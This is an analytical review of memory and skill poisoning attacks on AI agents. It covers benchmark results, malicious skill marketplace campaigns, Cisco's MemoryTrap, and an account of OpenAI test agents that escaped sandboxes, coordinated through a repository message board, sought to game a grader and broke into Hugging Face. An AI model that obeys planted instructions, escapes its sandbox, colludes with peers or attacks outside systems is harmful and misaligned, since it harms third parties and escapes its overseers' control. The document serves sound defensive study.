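Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. HERMES saved the planted content in 66.7% of cases and OpenClaw in 34.3%. The saved content then influenced a related task in the next session 64.7% of the time in HERMES and 17.4% in OpenClaw. The researchers call this second rate retrieval success, but it counts changes in behaviour and so combines $g$ and $a$. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and then averaging across classes gives about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

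HERMES has a looser rule than OpenClaw about what to save, and it condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters. It loads its saved memory into the context at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that save and retrieve memories more freely, to do better on long tasks, are easier to poison. This seems likely, but they compared two products that differ in several ways. A test that changed only the saving rule in one agent would be more convincing.

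One of the six attack classes is a fabricated record of a past success, much like MemoryGraft's. Both agents saved these records more often than they obeyed an explicit command to remember something: 31.7% against 18.3% for OpenClaw, and 73.3% against 42.7% for HERMES. But the records influenced later behaviour less often than the commands did, at 11.7% against 44.2% for OpenClaw and 35.5% against 86.3% for HERMES, because the agent still weighs a saved record against its own judgement. An accidental exploit would usually look like one of these records rather than a command.

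The results for skills were worse. HERMES, the only one of the two that writes its own skills, turned a planted procedure into a skill in 58.3% of cases and later followed it in 61.7% of those. HERMES also revises its skills after using them and treats every step that ran without an error as validated. Dash and colleagues argue that a bad step could therefore become harder to remove with each revision, as later steps come to depend on it. The argument is reasonable, but MPBench can't test it because it has only one follow-up session.

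### One planted instruction over sixty sessions

MemoryDojo follows an entry for longer. Yang and colleagues placed a single instruction in something the agent read during its first session, meant to make it do something such as recommend a particular hotel or make a small payment. The attacker did nothing more while the agent worked on ordinary tasks for up to 60 sessions. The researchers compared five memory systems and had a model tune the instruction's wording for each one, using separate practice tasks.

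The table shows percentages for GPT-5.6 Luna on runs that stayed within one kind of work. The last three columns count all tasks after the first session.

| Memory system | Written | Retrieved | Acted on | Acted on, tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9 | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Memora | 97.9 | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |
| Letta | 98.9 | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
| Mem0 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
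| Graphiti | 98.4 | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |

Four of the five systems saved the instruction almost every time, but they differed widely in how often they retrieved it. With the original wording, agents acted on the instruction in about a quarter of the tasks where they retrieved it, but in about a seventh with Mem0.

The instruction also spread to new entries through the records of sessions in which an agent had obeyed or mentioned it. With the original wording, 18–40% of the tasks that retrieved the instruction retrieved at least one of these later copies. With the tuned wording, 37–63% did. Most of these tasks also retrieved the original entry, and only 1–8% of retrievals with the original wording involved copies alone. If somebody had deleted the original entry after the copies had formed, and the search had otherwise returned the same entries, 18–40% of the exposures with the original wording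 would still have occurred.

Yang and colleagues suggest that an instruction may look like an established requirement when several entries repeat it. Their benchmark probably understates this repetition because it leaves retrieved entries out of each new record to avoid saving old memories again. A real system might not exclude them.

Despite these copies, agents in four of the five systems acted on the instruction less often after 30 sessions than in the first ten, in runs that mixed four kinds of work. Letta stayed at about 15%, probably because it keeps part of its memory in the context of every session, whatever the search returns. The entry seems to fade slowly while leaving copies behind, rather than spread like an exploit with a propagation factor above 1.

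Older material in the store weakened the attack further. Agents that had about 50 harmless conversations in memory before they met the tuned instruction acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks. Agents using Letta never did, possibly because the existing notes kept the instruction out of the part of memory that is always visible. But a low rate per task can still affect many users of a store. With Memora, the attack succeeded in at least one task in 45% of runs.

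A task's relevance to the tuned instruction affected whether agents followed it more than whether A-MEM retrieved it. In the mixed runs without the earlier conversations, A-MEM retrieved the instruction in 82% of tasks of the kind it targeted and in 66% of other tasks. Once it was retrieved, agents followed it 27% of the time in targeted tasks and 5% of the time in the others. An exploit for one kind of test may therefore be retrieved in many unrelated tasks but have little effect on them.

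The tuned instructions, written to target GPT-5.6 Luna, also worked on three other models, though unevenly. With Letta, GLM-5.3-Flash retrieved the instruction in every later task and acted on it in 15%, while Luna retrieved it in 72% and acted on it in 46%. Zang and colleagues also found that planted text could succeed on combinations of agent, memory and model that they had not used to design it. Both results are about reusing an attacker's text against different models. In MemoryDojo, the researchers changed the task model and the memory model together, so no model read what a different one had saved. The experiments by Hu and colleagues remain better evidence that a stored exploit can pass between models.

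### What summarising removes and keeps

Mem0 saved the original instruction only 60.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues think this is because it asks a model to extract facts from each session and discards the rest. Graphiti lost the instruction at a later stage. In one run the researchers inspected, it had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how people and things were related, which left out the instruction.

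Summarising therefore offers some accidental protection, though an attacker who expects it can get around much of it. The *MemPoison* attack, by a different team from the benchmark of that name, targets memory systems that extract and rewrite text before storing it. Earlier attacks tended to fail on these systems because the odd-looking part of the text was dropped or stored apart from the rest. *MemPoison* ties the parts together in one coherent statement and exploits the fact that rewriting models tend to leave names unchanged. Its highest success rate was 95%.

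That tendency could matter for accidental exploits too. An exploit often depends on a specific file, setting or command, which a summary would probably keep, while the circumstances that made it a bad idea take more words to explain and are easier to drop. Repetition may also make an entry more likely to be saved. Dash and colleagues found that when planted content repeated a claim in several places, agents condensing their context treated the repetition as a sign of importance. OpenClaw saved the claim in 45.1% of such cases and HERMES in 85.2%. A coding agent that tries the same workaround five times before the tests pass could create similar repetition in its own context.

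### Why the rates do not transfer to accidents

An attack's wording can make an enormous difference to its success. Pulipaka and colleagues compared their attack with a simpler one, which put the same kind of false fact into an invented user review at the end of the document. GPT-5.5 saved the fact about conversation in 4.2% of cases with the simpler attack and 99.8% with wording found by an automated search. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rates were 79.0% and 96.2%. In MemoryDojo, tuning tripled the share of tasks affected with Letta but barely changed it with Graphiti. Accidental exploits are not tuned, so the highest rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often such exploits would spread.

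Attackers also choose the target, and researchers test the attack mostly on requests that match it. Rates are very low for unrelated requests, so the results depend heavily on this match. An accidental exploit affects whatever tasks resemble the one where it arose, which might be half a team's work or almost none of it.

However, the attack rates may understate how often accidental exploits would spread, because an accidental exploit has some advantages that a planted entry lacks. It really did produce a pass, which is what a library like Skill1's checks and rewards. Its description comes from a real task, so it may resemble later tasks without any tuning. Several agents may discover it independently, whereas most of these attackers planted only one entry. It may also arouse less suspicion, since a model that refuses to remember an instruction to send money to a stranger could well accept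 a note about getting a slow test suite to finish.

How a store behaves, including how long an entry stays available and whether it leaves copies, does not depend on anyone's intentions, so findings about this behavior are more likely to carry over than the rates are.

### Mistaking a bad memory for a bad model

When a poisoned agent misbehaves, its operators may look for the cause in the model rather than in its memory. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a company whose reports to its board begin to include customer numbers that its own rules prohibit. The company tests and retrains the model, but the numbers come back because the cause is a fake compliance policy that somebody uploaded to the agents' shared store three months earlier.

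The researchers wrote 70 such policies, 50 for finance and 20 for healthcare, and gave three cooperating agents a memory store containing them. A safety classifier trained partly on memory poisoning missed 65 of the 70 at all 20 checkpoints. In 59 of those 65 cases, the agents cited the fake policy as their authority and then broke the real rule. This fits the earlier evidence that agents can treat a label such as "accepted" as permission. In simulations of 20 sessions, the agents' safety score fell to 19.3% of its initial level within five sessions and stayed there. The effect may have lasted longer than in MemoryDojo because the policies were written to suit every request in their field.

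The researchers then applied Who&When, an existing tool for finding the causes of failures in multi-agent systems, to 64 cases with confirmed harm. One of its three methods attributed the harm to the model in every case. But Who&When identifies the cause of ordinary failures only 53.5% of the time, so a careful investigator might do considerably better.

Ahad and colleagues also present a theorem that any series of session logs from an agent with a poisoned memory could be identical to those of an agent that has a clean memory but is misaligned, meaning that its own tendencies conflict with its developers' intentions. They conclude that no examination of the model can tell the two apart. The theorem holds only if the logs omit what the search retrieved, since a clean memory could not have supplied the fake policy. The conclusion also seems too strong, because an investigator can run the same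 model with an empty store, as Shao and colleagues did when they compared refusals with and without saved strategies. If the bad behaviour disappears, the store is the likely source. Ahad and colleagues' own counterfactual test identified the responsible entry in 87.5% of cases.

The practical warning holds even if the theorem proves less than claimed. In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who blames the model may retrain it when they should have quarantined the memory, or tighten a filter on the agent's answers when the problem was in what it retrieved. An investigation that stops at the agent's final output will miss the copies left by a bad entry. Similarly, users can't correct an outdated preference if the agent presents the resulting behaviour as its general way of working.

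When an attacker wrote the memory entry, deleting it and its copies removes the cause of the exploit. It is harder to tell whether the model or the memory is to blame when an agent wrote the entry after cheating on a test, because the model can invent the same trick again. In that case, cleaning the store is not a complete remedy, and neither is retraining the model.

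## What has been observed in products and skill marketplaces

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what went into a store and which agents read it. Nobody has that control over a public skill marketplace. Marketplace records show what people share, but they usually end at the download, so what a skill did afterward is often unknown.

### From author to agent

A published skill is a folder containing a main file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts. SKILL.md contains a short description and the instructions. According to *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026), agents such as Claude Code and Codex keep only the description in context until a task seems to need the skill, and then load the rest. A user or an agent installs a skill by copying its folder to where the agent looks for skills.

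Most of the observed cases involve two marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Dash and colleagues attacked in their experiments. According to *SkillProbe* (2026), ClawHub scans skills after publication, using the malware service VirusTotal and a language model that reads the code. Skills.sh, which belongs to the cloud company Vercel, indexes public GitHub repositories, ranks their skills by installs, and lets users install one with a single command (*@skills*, 2026). Many developers use neither marketplace and copy folders from one GitHub repository to another. In *GitSkills* (2026), a dataset of skills on GitHub, 50.5% of the files are exact copies of another file.

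An installed skill runs with whatever access the agent has, which may include the user's files, command line, network connection and saved passwords. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. It found evidence that half could run commands and 13% could reach passwords or similar credentials. Many useful skills need such access, but users have little chance to see it before installing.

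The format has a field where authors can list the tools a skill uses. In at least one major agent, this field turns off the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available, even though it looks like a request for permission. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header used the field, and 59% of those listed less than the skill could do.

Most skills show no sign that other users have checked them. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that 77.86% of the listings on ClawHub had neither a star nor a comment in June 2026. The median skill had 515 downloads, while the top tenth accounted for 47% of all downloads, so the possible reach of a bad skill depends greatly on its popularity.

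### Growth since late 2025

Within months of the format's appearance in late 2025, one marketplace listed more than 40,000 skills, most of them unvetted community contributions, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings in March 2026 to 65,175 in June. Growth then slowed, with 68,096 listings in mid-July.

The numbers on GitHub are much larger. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) cites a count of about 1.6 million distinct skills in nearly 260,000 repositories within ten months. These figures can't be directly compared or added together, because some include copies and others exclude them, and a skill on GitHub may also appear on several marketplaces.

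Agents write some public skill files as well as reading them. At least 14.4% of the roughly 138,000 files studied in *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) are explicitly marked as AI-written, and many generated files probably have no mark. The marks don't show whether an agent derived a skill from its own earlier work, as Skill1's agent does, or wrote it on request.

### ClawHavoc

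In the best-known attack on a marketplace, attackers published 28 malicious skills on ClawHub between 27 and 29 January 2026 and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February, according to OpenSourceMalware, which found them. The attackers disguised the skills as tools for automated cryptocurrency trading and used them to deliver programs that steal information from Mac and Windows computers.

The security company Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi had audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of which belonged to the campaign. The campaign's skills contained instructions for the agent or its user to install a supposed prerequisite, which was a known password stealer for Macs. Help Net Security lists browser logins, keychain passwords and cryptocurrency wallets among its targets. Gandhi and colleagues cite another analysis that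 attributed 1,184 malicious packages to the campaign. None of these counts measures how many people ran the malware.

The ClawHavoc attackers published hundreds of entries themselves and did not need one agent to copy from another. ClawHavoc is therefore good evidence of how easy it was to write to the store, but it provides little evidence about a propagation factor.

### How common malicious skills are

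Koi's audit implies that about 12% of the skills on ClawHub were malicious in early February, and Unit 42, a security company's research group, cites another firm's estimate of 17%. Both figures date from when the marketplace was new and under attack. Surveys of more skills over longer periods have produced very different numbers, largely because they count different things.

The lowest rate, 0.16%, comes from *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), which started with 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious by observing their behavior. This is a minimum because the researchers ran only the 4,287 skills that an earlier screen had marked as suspicious. A single actor accounted for 54.1% of the malicious activity. The platforms removed all 157 skills after the researchers reported them.

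Pandey and colleagues rated 5.4% of their sample as malicious or suspicious. About a third of these, the largest group, were openly offered as hacking tools, which a security tester might want. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that the marketplaces' own scanners labelled 46.8% of skills suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on skills.sh and 6% on a third site. This range suggests that the scanners differ at least as much as the skills do. On ClawHub alone, three scanners gave conflicting ratings to 23,702 of the 61,990 skills that all of them had rated.

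Companies that sell security products produced many of these figures, and their headlines can be misleading. Snyk (2026) announced that it had found 1,467 "malicious payloads", but the *Technical Report* (2026) on the same 3,984 skills lists 76 confirmed ones. The larger number is 36.8% of the sample, the same share that Gandhi and colleagues say Snyk reported as having potential security flaws of any kind. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), an early academic survey of 31,132 skills from December 2025, warns that rates from such a young ecosystem are likely to be unstable.

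### Copies that turned malicious

In July 2026, an attacker attracted installs for harmless skills before adding anything malicious to them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from repository histories and archived pages. On 2 July, the attacker copied the entire code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. By 5 July, the copied skills were getting installs on skills.sh, and their files were still identical to the legitimate ones.

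On 11 July, the attacker put the same new setup guide in seven places in the repository. It told agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. The program collected passwords, access keys and other credentials from the computer and sent them to the attacker. That day, the family's leading skill ranked eighth on the marketplace's list of trending skills.

The main file of each skill still described a legitimate task. An agent would open the setup guide only if it needed to install Paperclip, and several skills referred to another skill that led to the guide. The guide called the attacker's copy the only supported way to install Paperclip and told agents not to use the genuine package. Like the "accepted" labels in Vaid's experiments, this wording presented the bad option as approved.

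By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity stresses that this is not a count of people. Vercel counts installs without identifying unique users, and the total combines installs of several skills that refer to one another. An install also does not mean that the malware ran, because the agent first had to open the guide and follow it, or the user had to run the attacker's copy of Paperclip. Zenity saw the skills collect credentials in its own tests but does not know how many victims there were.

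The comparison with ordinary software packages is more informative than the install count. The same attacker twice uploaded malicious packages to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for about three weeks and trended throughout July. After Zenity reported them, Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours. Copies may remain elsewhere, and TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users must delete installed copies themselves.

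### A test that reached 26,000 agents

The security company AIR ran a similar test, which The Hacker News (2026) reported in June. AIR described its skill as a way to build web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. The company submitted it to a GitHub collection of 156 skills that had around 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared to share the collection's popularity. AIR also advertised it to marketers and designers on Instagram.

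The skill told agents to install some software by following the instructions on a website that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to Google's documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill as safe. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

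AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents this way. It counted the addresses it received, and an agent had to run the script to send one, so the figure, if right, is more informative than an install count. But the number comes only from AIR, which was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time. The method is easier to believe than the number, since it only requires that a scanner either doesn't read a page the skill links to or reads it too early.

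### Why a safe skill may not stay safe

A review covers a skill's files only as they were when reviewed. In the Paperclip case, the files changed while the listing kept its name, installs and ranking. People who had already copied the clean version probably kept it unless they updated, but everyone who installed the skill after the change got the malicious version.

An installed copy of a skill can also start to behave differently while its text stays the same. AIR did this with a web page, but a change in software that the skill depends on can do the same. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of the skills they studied declared such a dependency, and 2,830 of those did not specify an exact version for at least one. The agent may then install whatever version is current. If somebody takes over the package or releases a faulty update, the skill becomes unsafe without its author changing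 anything.

The risk from a skill can also depend on which other skills are installed. Gandhi and colleagues found a skill that retrieves old conversations and another, by a different developer, that posts to Slack. Their scan of individual skills found no flaw in either. But when an old conversation contained a planted instruction, an agent with both skills posted an unauthorised message in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5.

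A shortcut written in good faith can likewise become unsafe if the project that uses it changes.

### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a way to plant lasting instructions in Claude Code and called it MemoryTrap. The attack began when a user asked the agent to set up a code repository. The agent offered to install the required packages, and the user agreed. One package contained a script that ran during installation.

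The script overwrote the memory files of every project on the computer. It also changed a global setting so that an attacker-chosen command ran before each user prompt and added its output to the agent's context. To stop the user from turning memory off, it altered the command that starts Claude Code so that memory was turned back on at every launch. The planted instructions therefore persisted across sessions, projects and restarts.

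In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code put the notes it loads into every session in the system prompt, which contains the developer's basic instructions to the model and carries more authority than most other text. When the researchers asked a poisoned agent where to store an access key for an outside service, it recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it, and gave no warning.

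In response, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50 of Claude Code. This reduces the authority of a planted note, but a malicious script can still write one. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the computer's user, and any script running as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. That position is partly convincing, because a script with this much access could have stolen the user's passwords without using the agent. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the researchers calls the change the right fix for the attack path they found, but worries that other agents still trust their memories too readily.

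There is less evidence that such a memory would spread to other agents. Idan Habler, one of the researchers, warns in Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* that a poisoned memory might reach other users' conversations, or the subagents that an agent gives part of its work to. That would happen if they read the same memory. However, Cisco's published demonstration was a researchers' test involving one user's computer, not an attack found in use.

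### Shortcuts written in good faith

All of these cases involved attackers or researchers acting as attackers. A developer who publishes a skill telling agents to skip slow tests may be trying to help, and a scanner would find no malware in the skill.

Well-meant skills also contain flaws. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contained skills. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the scanner's findings, which came from 41 distinct vulnerabilities, and none of the affected skills was malicious. Eight of the vulnerabilities made it possible to bypass a required approval. Another five could turn text from an outside source into instructions that the agent would follow in later sessions. The analysts rated most of the findings as low-severity, partly because an attacker would need particular conditions to use them. The approval bypasses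 are the most similar to the exploits discussed here because they get around a restriction, but they are weaknesses that somebody could use, and the study did not track where the skills went.

Skills without such flaws can still make agents less safe. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found in laboratory tests that benign skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks and the rate of unsafe actions on harmful requests by 10.3 percentage points each.

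*How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that studies of skills have mostly treated them as static. Seddik's study seems to come closest to measuring how they spread. Seddik used the dated histories of GitHub repositories to work out which repository had copied a skill from which, in about 2.19 million cases where a repository acquired a skill. Most repositories that acquired a skill passed it on to no others, while a few were the source of almost all copies. One skill, a set of guidelines for web design, reached 972 repositories over 12 generations of copying.

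Developers on GitHub usually copied whole collections of skills instead of choosing single ones. A bad skill in a popular collection could therefore spread widely without anyone having judged it useful, and before any agent had used it. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, each agent had to adopt a hack for itself.

Corrections spread much less well. Only 20.9% of copies incorporated a later edit to their source, so if an author removed a harmful shortcut, about four in five copies would still contain it. The low update rate also offers some protection when an attacker edits the original.

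Seddik also flagged skills that contained executable programs, approved tools in advance or gave risky instructions. It is mildly reassuring that these skills reached fewer repositories than expected by chance, but the flags are based on what a skill is able to do, so advice to skip a slow test would probably not trigger them. The reconstruction is also better at finding distributors than authors. In 1,534 cases where an installer had recorded the true source, Seddik's method identified it only 26.7% of the time. In most of the other cases, it credited a large collection instead.

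There appears to be no published measurement of how far good-faith shortcuts spread through marketplaces. To measure this, researchers would first have to identify the shortcuts by working out what a skill's advice does to a test or a rule. They would also need records of agents at work, because an install or a copied folder shows only that the skill was written to another store. None of the marketplace figures show whether an agent ever loaded the skill and then took the shortcut.

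## The 2026 case of OpenAI agents sharing exploits through a package repository

In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had shared their methods through a software repository that OpenAI never intended them to use as a memory. Investigators had records that marketplaces lack, showing what agents wrote to the repository, which agents read it and what those agents did next.

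OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an outside inquiry the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and on a copy of the messages in the repository.

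### From stray files to a message board

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that often have no internet access. The agents still need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package repository made by JFrog that OpenAI ran on its own servers. Many agents used the same login. They could both read and write files in the repository, and the files stayed there after the run that wrote them ended.

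The package repository became a shared store, though nobody had designed it as one. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) describes it as simultaneously a source of packages, a target for agents seeking more access, and a memory between agents.

The first known stray file dates from 20 April. On 8 May, during a training run, an agent needed Google Drive documents it couldn't reach to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to make the repository fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From 13 May, other agents exploring the repository found such notes and began to add requests and replies.

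The agents needed only their ordinary login details at this stage and did not exploit a software vulnerability. Agents running different models and doing different evaluations could all use the board, according to SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026), an account of a talk by two OpenAI employees.

The notes soon included methods as well as requests. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the repository, relying partly on information from the board. According to OpenAI's list of events, agents first explicitly shared that technique on 26 June. That day, agents also gained administrator rights over the repository, and until early July they used the board to exchange commands, results and login details.

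People at OpenAI noticed parts of this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced unusual network activity to an evaluation in which agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the next incident, a week later, did not know about the board or what it meant.

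### The clean-up and the second board

Heavy use by the agents brought the repository down late on 4 July. Over the next two days, OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' login details, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and started a fresh copy. This erased the board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* reports that this first board had by then reached hundreds of thousands of messages, though many of these may have been fragments of files, as they were on the second board.

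Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The evaluation behind the incident was ExploitGym, in which an agent must use a known vulnerability in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. The earliest runs in the outside investigators' data began at about 21:00 UTC. By 17:00 the next day, agents were leaving each other messages in the repository again.

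The clean-up had removed the shared login, but the agents' new method didn't need one. They could create folders in the part of the repository that held copies of downloaded software, and they wrote their messages in the folder names.

The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE10841. It had concluded that the vulnerability it was told to use could not reveal the flag, and it had noticed traces of other agents in the repository. Late on 8 July, it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had set up a smaller board by another method a few hours earlier, so agents had come up with the idea of a board at least twice within a day.

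### How the board worked as a memory

Unlike Skill1's library, the board let any agent post anything. Agents found messages by listing the folders, and they learned to begin their own messages with letters that put them at the top of the list. When the list became unwieldy, two agents independently thought of creating mailboxes, and others copied the idea.

On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. A signature could prove that two messages came from the same agent, but not that the advice in them was sound. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

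Unfinished work passed from one run to the next through the board. About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on what agents on the board had found so far about cheating. The second agent, called PHASEONE[big] in the published record, later coordinated work by hundreds of agents.

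Agents could also learn things from the board that they could not have learned from any single run. An agent stops when it submits its answer, so it never sees the scoring. Some agents therefore left behind scripts that reported to the board after the agents had finished. These scripts could have spoiled an agent's own submission and offered it no benefit. Agents near the end of their budgets took the risk anyway, often because other agents had recruited them.

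Within hours, the board had a method for calculating the flag for any task. Submitting a calculated flag would have earned full marks, because OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how agents had obtained it. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check, so much of their later effort went into getting past this imagined check. Agents also posted warnings about it, which newcomers accepted, so the mistake spread through the board along with the exploit.

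### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier runs, or other clues about the grader. On 10 July, one of them found login details that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed, and posted them to the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents left other work to join in. By the afternoon, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

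They ran code on 41 data-processing workers, obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. The attack had already slowed because many agents, including all eleven identified as its main coordinators, had stopped running early on 12 July. The outside investigators don't know why they stopped. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

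Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined the attack, though some perhaps only briefly.

That adoption rate is very high, but it doesn't apply to agents in general. Most of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched never found the board, so the 700 were at most a few percent of the total. Those that found it were usually already looking for a way to cheat. In terms of the three steps, retrieval was rare, but use was very common among agents already inclined to cheat.

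The board also connected agents running two different models. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. One GPT-5.6 agent used Hugging Face login details from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another reproduced the method of running commands on a server. Instances of the research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents, did most of the damage.

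### Why agents joined

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If OpenAI counted each task once, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that the intended vulnerability isn't enough to get the flag in 30–40% of the tasks. This is more than the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, perhaps because agents had found other ways to get some of the flags.

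In the model of spread, hard tasks favour exploits already in circulation. In this case, the difficulty of the tasks had an earlier effect, because it led agents to start searching the repository.

Agents given a higher reasoning effort, meaning OpenAI allowed them more reasoning on a task, were also more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up on the board. This may be partly because an agent that runs for days has more time to come across the messages. OpenAI did not separate this effect from any tendency of long reasoning to make agents misbehave.

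Agents on the board could see that others were already taking part. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated before running unauthorised code at Hugging Face. A third agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

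Wijk and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. By its count, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier runs. Only 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with their own problem, even if others had given them the idea.

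A few agents read about the attack, called it unethical and left. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed the email obeyed. But such objections rarely changed what agents did. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

### Three ways the behaviour outlived a run

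The behaviour survived in the store's entries, in leftover access material and probably in a model's weights.

The entries are the simplest of these. Any later agent could read them, and agents kept doing so after the main attack. Wijk and colleagues mention a group that rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted message signing. When a technical fault reset one agent to an earlier state, it found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending.

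On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to create a new administrator login. They didn't need to repeat the original break-in or to have read any of the discussion around it, so deleting the messages would not have prevented this. Even deleting the keys might not have been enough, because agents had also copied material to outside services, and a stolen key works until someone replaces it.

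The third route is training. The research model that drove the attack had trained during the weeks when the first board was in use. If an agent finds an answer by an improvised method and passes its task, reinforcement learning makes later copies of the model slightly more likely to try such methods, even if the original notes no longer exist.

OpenAI found signs of this when it reviewed the reasoning its models had produced in training. In rare cases, agents without any official means of communication had left notes in shared systems, often as a memory for themselves. Other agents found the notes and realised they could use the same place to collaborate. Over one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the rate of more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI says training reinforced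 the behaviour. It thinks the behaviour initially generalised from other training, in which agents had an official tool for working together and cooperation helped.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit began in one model's weights and reached other models as text. OpenAI's account suggests that text in a store can also help shape a model's weights.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the other two routes. The rise during training comes from a single run, with no comparison model trained on the same tasks without a board. The agents' behaviour in July also fits a general tendency better than a remembered trick. Many reacted to the board with astonishment, one with "OH MY GOD!", and PHASEONE10841 began using folder names as messages only about seven hours after creating its first folder.

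### What clearing the store left in place

The clean-up of 5 and 6 July erased the entries, revoked the login details and closed the known routes to the internet. It briefly had some effect, since three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed. But it did not change the research model's weights or most of the conditions that had produced the first board. Agents still shared a repository they could write to, and many still had impossible tasks.

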